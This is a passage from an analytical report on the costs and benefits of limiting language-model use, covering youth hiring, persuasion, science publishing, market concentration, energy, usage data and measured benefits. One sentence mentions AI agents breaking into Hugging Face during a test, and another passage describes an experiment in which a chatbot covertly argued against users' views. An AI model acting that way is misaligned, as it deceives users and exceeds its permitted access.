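The gap between exposed and less exposed jobs is about 21 percentage points in both American employment and French hiring, but hiring can fall sharply while employment changes little. Suppose French firms have 1,000 young people in exposed jobs, and that 300 join and 300 leave each year. After the changes in the table, 216 join and 231 leave, so employment falls by only 15 people a year, or 1.5%. At that rate, it would take about seven years to fall by as much as it did in the United States. This helps to explain why Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. That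 comparison also covers workers of all ages, for whom the American study found no widespread job losses either. A graduate looking for work is still worse off, because there are fewer openings and fewer people are leaving their jobs.

Statistics Canada has found less evidence that AI is harming employment. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. According to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, it grew more slowly for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, and more slowly for people without a degree. If AI were the main cause, one would expect graduates to do worse, since their jobs are usually more exposed. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to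 blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer study from the agency reached a similar conclusion. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) adds that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Age groups may account for some of the difference. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth job market is mainly among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers work as programmers or translators, so a youth unemployment figure that includes them could easily hide an effect on 23-year-olds in office jobs. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people were having more difficulty getting hired in highly exposed occupations, but that trend began in 2019. In Sweden, a study that compared workers within the same employer found a 6.5%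 relative fall in exposed jobs at ages 22 to 25, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in the jobs most exposed to it, but nobody knows by how much. The effect may grow. In early 2026, Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 French firms, which expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

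Governments could pay firms to hire instead of limiting AI. The most exposed French occupations now take on about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts. If that is a 28% fall, they still hire about 190,000. If hiring had fallen by only 7.5%, as it did in the least exposed jobs, they would hire about 55,000 more. Suppose a subsidy of €5,000 per hire, the amount France paid smaller employers for taking on an apprentice in 2025, brought back all 55,000. The government would also have to pay it for the other 190,000, so the total cost would be about €1.2 billion a year, or 0.04% of French GDP. The subsidy might well bring back fewer people. But a general limit on LLMs would almost certainly cost more than 0.04% of GDP, and it would also take the tool away from workers it helps.

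### Persuasion and elections

An LLM can answer each objection a person raises, at any hour, for almost nothing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was better than debate champions at changing people's minds, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), models persuaded mostly by filling their replies with factual claims, which may explain the later result. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

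Many people worry more that a company could secretly bias a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

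The difference is probably due to how much argument people received. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, which probably didn't happen often, and arguing too hard would have revealed its purpose. The open chatbot could argue its case throughout the conversation.

Even 1 point could matter in a close election. Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by about 0.9 points. If a third of voters used the same biased chatbot and 1% of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about 0.7 points, almost enough to reverse that result. But people change their vote less easily than their view of one economic policy, and a company that did this in secret would have to keep its staff from revealing it.

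Open persuasion is much more powerful, but voters have to be persuaded to take part. Participants in an experiment have agreed to a conversation, whereas most voters turn canvassers away. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and estimated that its average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. AI may do better than canvassers, but it will also have to get people to listen. Persuasive chatbots can also do good. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with an LLM, and their belief in it fell by about 20% on average. The effect was still there two months later.

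Plain mistakes may be a more immediate problem. In an AP-NORC poll before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. A nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on how, when and where to vote, and 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) gives error rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers.

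A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting. Companies can easily prevent this, with almost no loss to users, by having chatbots send every question about voting procedures to the official election website. A law could also forbid companies from secretly making their chatbots favor a political position, and outside testers could check by asking each chatbot the same questions repeatedly. Since 2019, California has required bots that try to influence a vote to disclose that they are bots, but this does not reveal a hidden political slant to people who already know they are talking to ChatGPT. A general limit on use would reduce both problems, but it would also stop people from using a chatbot to understand a ballot measure.

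### More papers than people can check

LLMs have made it much easier to write something that looks like a scientific paper, but checking one still takes an expert's time. If submissions double and the number of reviewers stays the same, each paper gets half as much attention, or authors wait longer.

This has happened at arXiv, a website where scientists post papers without waiting for peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October the site limited each person to two submissions a month. It described the limit as a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

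Submissions then rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with about 3% a month during the two years in which submissions doubled. The record therefore doesn't quite show that the limit failed, but one month is too short to tell whether the limit caused the slower growth.

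The limit will probably have a small effect, though. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper each in a month and 2,000 people submit five each. A limit of two each would cut the total from 40,000 to 34,000. But most papers have several authors, so prolific authors can ask colleagues to submit the rest, and then the total doesn't fall. The limit also affects careful scientists who happen to finish three good papers in the same month.

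More papers can also mean that more people take part in science. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that scientists on arXiv posted over a third more papers after they started using LLMs. Across the sites studied, the increase was especially large for researchers who were probably not native English speakers. Some of them may already have had good results but struggled to write them up. The study also found that polished prose is no longer a useful sign of quality, so reviewers can't save time by rejecting badly written papers.

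A ban on writing papers with LLMs would therefore hurt some of the people who gain most from them, and would be almost impossible to enforce because detection software is unreliable. Limiting submissions avoids the need for detection, since nobody has to know how the author wrote the paper. Institutions can also change what they accept or reward. In 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. The curl software project, which had paid people to report security flaws, ended the payments in January 2026 after receiving a large number of worthless reports, many of them written with AI.

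Public knowledge can also suffer when people stop contributing to it. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity there fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets an answer faster, but nobody else can read or correct it. None of the measures above would fix this. A limit on use might fix it, but programmers would have to give up a tool they evidently prefer.

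### A few companies between people and information

The company that runs a chatbot decides which sources it searches and how it handles disputed subjects. Users get one answer, whereas newspaper readers can compare several front pages and see what each editor chose. If a few companies answer most of the public's questions, they also influence which writers and websites people read. In a 2025 analysis of Google searches, the Pew Research Center found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, and in 15% when none did. The two kinds of search may have differed in other ways, but a site that loses half its readers may close, leaving fewer sources for everyone.

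One employee can change the answers millions of people get. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so strange. They would be less likely to notice a subtle change, though the eight-week experiment suggests it would also persuade fewer people.

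Companies could also gain power over workers. An employer has little reason to pay a worker more than an acceptable alternative would cost. Suppose a translator earns $70,000, and an LLM with a part-time editor could do similar work for $45,000. Her employer can use that figure to refuse a raise or cut her pay, even if it never buys the LLM. Strikes also put much less pressure on employers if a model can keep the work going. And if only two or three companies sell good enough models, they can later raise their prices and take most of what employers save.

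Little of this has shown up in pay so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted by hiring fewer people, with little change in base pay. Competition among AI companies has also been strong. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was typically falling by a factor of about 50 a year. Open-weight models make it harder for any company to charge too much, because customers can run them without paying the developer.

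A limit on use could make concentration worse. If a government requires an expensive licence, the largest companies can afford it, but a small rival may not be able to. If a developer gives its best model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, those organisations gain an advantage over everybody else. Such a restriction may still be justified to keep a dangerous capability from criminals. Competition law and a duty to publish a chatbot's standing instructions would address concentration more directly. Workers can also bargain over AI. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won an agreement that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating AI-written text as a writer's source material.

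These remedies assume that employers still need people. If AI could do nearly every job for less than it costs a person to live, unions would have little to bargain with, and the models' owners could end up with most of the world's income. This is a serious worry about future models, but limiting how people use today's chatbots would do little about it.

### Electricity and water

A single question to a chatbot uses very little electricity. In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what a microwave oven uses in a second. Epoch AI had independently estimated about 0.3. Elsworth and colleagues (2025), at Google, measured 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text question to Gemini. These figures are for short exchanges and leave out training. Epoch AI estimated that a question about a novel-length document might take 40 watt-hours,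 more than 100 times as much, and an agent that works for hours can use far more.

ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At 0.34 watt-hours each, that comes to 850 megawatt-hours a day, an average of 35 megawatts, or about as much as 30,000 American homes use. Developers are building single sites that draw a gigawatt, nearly 30 times as much. Companies also use these sites to train new models, run agents and generate video, and they build them for the demand they expect in later years.

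Data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity used, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this consumption, since data centres also store photographs and run banking systems.

The local share can be much higher, because companies build where they find land, tax breaks and fast connections, often next to other data centres. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. A cluster of data centres can strain one region's grid while hardly affecting the national total. The grid has to meet demand on its busiest day, and a data centre may take two years to build, while a power station or a long transmission line can take much longer.

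This strain can raise prices. PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, D.C., and it pays power stations in advance to be available. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day to about $270 for the year that began in June 2025. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's cost to existing and expected data centres. This is about $140 per person in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

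However, data centres don't always raise electricity prices. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, and new customers help pay for it. Wiser and colleagues (2025), mainly at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that average prices between 2019 and 2024 tended to rise less in American states where demand grew more. This is possible while a grid has spare capacity, but PJM was running short of it.

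Estimates of water use vary even more. Elsworth and colleagues at Google give 0.26 millilitres per question, about five drops. Li, Ren and colleagues, in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), estimated 10 to 50 millilitres for a medium-length reply from GPT-3, an older and less efficient model. They also counted the water that power stations use to generate the electricity, which the Google figure leaves out. Either amount is tiny compared with the water used in a shower, but a data centre draws its cooling water from the local supply. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

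Using chatbots less does little to solve these problems. Someone who gives up 50 short questions a day saves about 6 kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly a dollar's worth of electricity, and the data centre may use the freed chips for something else. Regulators can instead make data centres pay. In 2025 Ohio approved a rule requiring new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. Other customers then don't have to pay for power lines built for a data centre that never needed them. A town that is short of water can require a data centre to use treated waste water or a cooling system that evaporates less, though low-evaporation systems often use more electricity.

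## What do people use language models for?

Opponents of restriction often say its supporters misunderstand how people use chatbots. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a ban on chatbots would also cover customer service, specialist professional tools and apps that describe a blind person's surroundings. She doubts that exceptions for good uses would solve the problem. A law might exempt the tutoring program from Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, but still stop a parent from using an ordinary chatbot to explain fractions.

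This is a good objection to a ban on all chatbots, but few lawmakers have proposed one. Huddleston's main example is a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. The original version would have barred companies from offering AI companions to minors, but let adults keep using chatbots after an age check.

The objection still matters for the break-even test because, if people used chatbots mainly as imaginary friends, they might lose little under a broad limit, and B would be small. Usage records can help check whether people mainly use chatbots this way, but they are much less useful for assessing rare dangers.

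### Sorting messages that nobody reads

The best-known study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed names and other identifying details, and then an LLM gave each message one of 24 labels, such as "translation" or "computer programming". The LLM also read up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because many messages make no sense alone. For example, "10 more" is only clear if you know that the user has just asked for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.

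The researchers saw only the totals. To check the LLM's labels, they had people and the LLM label the same messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations shared with users' consent. The two sets of labels mostly matched.

OpenAI now regularly publishes similar figures under the name Signals, using the same instructions for the LLM that does the sorting. It also adds a little random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out what any particular person wrote.

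The labels describe a message's topic but not the sender's purpose. A fraudster's request to make an email to a pensioner sound friendlier counts as writing. A question about how a poison works, from someone who plans to poison a relative, might count as tutoring. None of the 24 labels is for harmful requests, so the study does not measure how common they are.

### Mostly advice, writing and facts

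More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The newest figures on what they ask for cover September 2026 and come from a million messages a month. Rijo examined the files for the marketing news site PPC Land in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), and Southern reported the share of requests for looking things up in *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

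| Kind of request | Mid-2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 28.1% |
| Writing and editing | 24% | 21.4% |
| Looking up information | 24% | About 20% |
| Images and other media | 7% | 8.8% |
| Technical help, including coding | 5% | 4.6% |
| Everything else | About 11% | About 17% |

The first column comes from Chatterji and colleagues. OpenAI has since revised its series, so small differences between the columns may mean nothing. Practical guidance covers advice that depends on the person asking, such as a training plan for a runner with a bad knee. It also includes tutoring and teaching, which made up about 10% of all messages in the 2025 study. "Everything else" includes small talk, personal problems, role play and messages too unclear to sort.

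Work fell from 51.6% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, according to the revised series. The number of work messages still more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that help with decisions is the largest category of work requests among Americans, at 21.6%.

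The latest Economic Index from Anthropic (2026), published in June, sorts conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. About a sixth produced code or other technical work, even though these figures exclude Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Personal use accounted for about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends, when people asked for emotional support and medical advice more often.

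The two products also have different users. Among users whose first names OpenAI could classify, those with typically feminine names sent 51.8% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026. Women made up only 12% of the about 9,700 regular Claude users Anthropic surveyed in the spring. The survey isn't representative, but a gap that large suggests neither company's figures describe chatbot use in general.

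Independent surveys help fill the gap, and they are the main source on teenagers because the ChatGPT figures exclude anyone who gives an age under 18. In an AP-NORC poll in July 2025, 60% of American adults said they used AI to search for information, about 40% for work tasks, and 16% for companionship. In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 that autumn, 57% said they had used chatbots to look for information, 54% for schoolwork, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

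### Which claims about chatbots are wrong?

People don't use ChatGPT mainly for companionship. Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4% concerned games and role play. The claim that companionship is the main use of chatbots owes much to a 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review*, in which Marc Zao-Sanders ranked "therapy/companionship" as the top use of generative AI. He had collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles. Such posts are a poor guide to what is common, because people are much more likely to write about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that suggested a recipe.

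United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* goes further and lists "AI is our therapist or companion" as a myth. That is too strong, because a small share of messages can come from a large share of people. If 100 users send 2,000 messages a week and 48 of those messages (2.4%) are about personal matters or role play, one person could have sent all 48, or 16 people could have sent three each. Message counts alone don't show which is the case, but the AP-NORC poll suggests the second is closer to the truth.

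The share of messages that are for companionship may also have grown. In the latest figures, about 17% of messages fall outside the five main topics, up from about 11%, and Rijo found that people chat with ChatGPT more than they did two years ago. But even if all of that 17% were companionship, practical guidance would still be much more common.

Estimates of how many teenagers use language models for companionship depend heavily on the question asked. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once and that about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. It described companions as digital friends or characters. Some teenagers may have tried one out of curiosity and never gone back, but Common Sense also asked about apps built for companionship, which ChatGPT's records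 don't cover.

Chatbots also seem to have real uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. These figures somewhat overstate the typical person's interest because they exclude anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days. Frequent use doesn't prove that a product is good for people, as cigarettes show. But people who ask for recipes and have their letters corrected week after week are evidently getting something they want.

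About two-thirds of the writing requests in the 2025 study were for changes to text that the user had supplied, such as editing, translating or summarising it, rather than for new text. Pupils pasting in essay questions and copying out the answers is a real problem for schools, but most writing requests aren't of that kind.

Some critics never made these mistakes about usage. In her Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 post, Emily Bender discusses a family who write rough drafts of work emails, have ChatGPT polish them and then check that the result says what they meant. This is close to the typical writing request, and Bender accepts that the need behind it is often legitimate. But she objects that the family lose the chance to become better writers and to ask a colleague for help, and she thinks it is rude to send people synthetic text even if you have approved every word. Some people may find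 her argument unconvincing, but more accurate usage figures would not refute it.

Huddleston's point about definitions has more support. In February 2026, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of use on Claude's website and app, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder. A law that listed the permitted uses would have to be very long and would soon be out of date.

### One message in a million

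The typical uses of chatbots don't settle whether they are dangerous, because even a very rare use can involve many messages. If one ChatGPT message in a million asked for help with something that could kill a large number of people, that would be 2,500 messages a day at the mid-2025 volume of roughly 2.5 billion a day, or more than 900,000 a year.

Chatterji and colleagues' sample would contain about one of these messages, with a one-in-three chance of containing none. Signals wouldn't reveal them either, even if OpenAI added a label for them. Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer messages. In a sample of a million, a type of request can therefore make up 1 in 10,000 messages, or 250,000 a day, without appearing in the published data.

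Most of the 2,500 messages would come from people who mean no harm, such as novelists, worried parents and teenagers testing what the chatbot will refuse. If each sender asks about 100 such questions a year, about 9,000 people are asking. If one in 1,000 of them has both the intention and the means to go through with it, that leaves nine people. How alarming that is depends on how much the model adds to what they could do without it, which the uplift trials are designed to measure, and not on what the other billion users are doing.

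Public figures on harmful requests are hard to interpret. Automatic filters marked about 10% of user messages in WildChat as toxic, largely for sexual content. WildChat's users didn't need an account, which probably attracted people who wanted to write things they wouldn't write under their own name. Toxicity is also a poor measure of danger, since a filter would flag a crude joke but pass a polite question about an airport's ventilation system.

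The absence of a disaster so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT has been public for four years, and nobody has used it to cause mass death. But if the risk had been 10% a year, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of avoiding a catastrophe for all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Billions of safe conversations don't change this much if the danger comes from a handful of people or from the abilities of the next model. Asking people why they use language models wouldn't reveal much about the chance of a catastrophe either.

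However, the same arithmetic counts against a general limit. If one message in a million is dangerous, a general limit blocks 999,999 ordinary messages for each dangerous one. A filter that stopped 90% of dangerous messages and wrongly stopped one ordinary message in 1,000 would block 2,250 dangerous messages a day and about 2.5 million ordinary ones. That is more than 1,000 ordinary messages for each dangerous one, so a blocked message alone should not be grounds for calling the police. But 99.9% of ordinary use would continue as before, and most people who were wrongly refused could rephrase the question. A determined attacker could also rephrase it, or switch to an open-weight model that has no filter.

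Some harms are uncommon but still frequent enough to measure. OpenAI found signs of suicidal planning in the conversations of about 0.15% of users in a week, so it could test whether a new model handled those conversations better. Companies can't run the same kind of test for an event that may happen once or never.

### What the records leave out

Consumer chat logs cover a shrinking share of LLM use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Part of the apparent fall in coding may therefore come from programmers moving to tools outside the sample. The 2025 study also excluded logged-out ChatGPT users, deleted conversations and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

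OpenAI's study also left out banned accounts, which probably include many of the people whose requests matter most. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic banned their accounts, so a study of Claude with the same exclusions as OpenAI's would have left them out. Among children, too, the harmful uses differ from the usual ones. Spichak writes that many children use chatbots as a search engine or for homework, but that chatbots have also been linked to bullying, grooming and sexual images of children.

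Message counts are a poor measure of how much people use agents, because a person may type one instruction and leave the agent to work for hours. In Anthropic's June data, people who produced a blog post or article in the chat app or Cowork, an agent for office tasks, typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times. The typical Claude Code session had a single prompt. Anthropic says chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

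Nobody has good data on how people use open-weight models, because no company keeps a record when people run them on their own machines. The best available data comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that role play made up about half of the text that open-weight models processed on the service. Role play includes games and fiction, and it produces very long conversations, so this doesn't mean that half of the users wanted a companion. But the share is far higher than the 0.4% of ChatGPT messages that involve role play, which suggests that people use models with fewer restrictions for different things.

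Companies also produce most of the data and choose the categories. Six of the seven people who wrote the 2025 ChatGPT study worked at OpenAI. The company says it publishes Signals because isolated anecdotes can drive public debate (OpenAI (2026)). It is also defending lawsuits over users who became attached to ChatGPT, so it benefits when companionship looks rare. It sells advertising too, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) points out that a shift towards personal use could help that business. There is no sign that OpenAI has falsified anything, and the fall in work use it reported is unflattering to a company that wants business customers. But outsiders can't check the results by drawing their own sample.

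Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a small step towards outside research, a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude. The company still collected the data and gave the researchers totals rather than conversations. Protecting users' privacy is a good reason for this, but it meant that the groups had to trust the company's sampling. A regulator with the legal power to audit how the company sorts conversations, and to request totals for categories such as fraud or weapons, could learn more without publishing anyone's messages.

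The use that matters most for catastrophic risk may be inside the AI companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July don't appear in that month's ChatGPT figures, because OpenAI was running them in a test rather than for customers.

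## What benefits would be lost?

Usage records show what people ask language models to do, but not how much they benefit from the answers. In the break-even test, the lost benefit B is how much more people get from a model than they would from the next best alternative, such as a colleague, a textbook or an older program. Researchers have measured parts of that difference in clinics, software companies and households, as well as in the tutoring and therapy trials already described. The largest expected benefits of AI, such as cures for most diseases, are still forecasts.

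### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

The best medical evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for about four years and often have no senior doctor to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to read a red warning before continuing, but can then ignore it. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, with instructions that included Kenyan medical guidelines.

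*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study.

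A randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics then tested whether the tool affected patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably matters so much because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

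The trial didn't show that the tool prevents treatment failures, and it makes a large effect unlikely. The central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The model cost four cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, Penda paid about $8 in model fees for each failure it avoided. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the model fees, so even a small benefit can be worth having.

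Errors can fall a lot without much change in how patients do, because most people who visit such a clinic get better anyway. An unnecessary antibiotic rarely makes someone worse within two weeks. Missed high blood pressure can do serious harm years later, but clinicians with the tool were no better at finding it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases, so better use of the same model might help patients more.

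The advice can also be wrong. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when the clinics were using an earlier version of the tool. They found that it gave actively harmful advice in 7.8% of visits and fully removed a risk in the clinician's own notes in 8.0%. Penda's own audit of 100 cases that year found no unsafe advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases was about 1 in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards. The later trial found no sign that the newer version harmed patients, but it was too small to detect rare harms.

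In a study published in The Lancet in October 2026, Google's chatbot AMIE took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study shows that AMIE can take histories under supervision, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether patients benefit.

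All these patients had a trained clinician. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. Someone who can't reach a clinic might gain much more from a chatbot, but a bad answer that nobody checks might also hurt them.

### Why code piles up before it becomes software

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output with AI within a year. It measured output in pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. Monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

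Part of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues found a smaller gain, about 1.46 times, when they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and with coworkers' output in the same month. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more. The company paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, so an average firm would probably gain less.

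The extra code made more work for reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewed a growing share of the rest. Developers didn't undo changes more often, which is mildly reassuring, but they undo only the changes that someone notices are bad.

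Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. Developers who adopted the full range of AI tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps in the big app stores rose, but total use of new apps did not.

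To turn code into a finished product, someone has to decide what to build, check that it works and get people to use it. AI speeds up some of this work much more than the rest. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if it can't replace it at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. In a simplified version with a single stage, where code and human work start at 1 and count equally, output is

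(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Tripling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 24%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Any further increase requires more human work or AI that can do the human part.

A ban on coding tools would therefore sacrifice much less than the 180% figure suggests, though the loss could still be larger than the app stores show. Companies write a great deal of software for their own use, and a small program that saves one accountant an hour a week never appears in a store. The bottleneck may also ease as AI gets better at checking code.

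### How much would you have to be paid to give it up?

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so the companies' revenue is a poor guide to what users would lose. Economists instead try to measure consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,000 American users in March 2026 and asked whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person got a single offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

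If 50% of users refuse $10 to give up AI for a month, those users value the month at more than $10. Repeating this for other amounts gives a curve showing the share of users who would refuse each one. Adding up those shares for every dollar from zero to $500 gives the average value per user, which came to $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. By July 2026 the annual figure had reached $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*. The $183 billion is about 0.6% of American GDP.

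Half of users would have given up AI for about $11 a month, much less than the average of $124.50. The total depends heavily on the 12% who turned down even $500. The method assumes AI is worth exactly $500 to each of them, so they contribute about $60 of the average. If half of them had refused without really considering the offer, the estimate would fall by about a quarter. If some of them would need thousands of dollars, perhaps because their work depends on AI, the estimate is too low.

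Nobody in the survey had to act on their answer, and people often value things differently when real money is involved. Someone can also put off a task for one month, but might have to change jobs if the tools disappeared for good. And the estimate leaves out harm. A person who depends on a chatbot in an unhealthy way would also demand a lot of money to give it up, and the estimate would count that as a benefit.

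The survey's respondents also considered giving up AI while everyone else kept it, whereas a ban would take it from everyone. This can make a large difference. Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed, but on average would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Chatbots are probably more useful than TikTok, but some of their value may also come from keeping up with other users. For example, a job applicant who polishes a letter with ChatGPT because other applicants do would lose little if they all had to stop.

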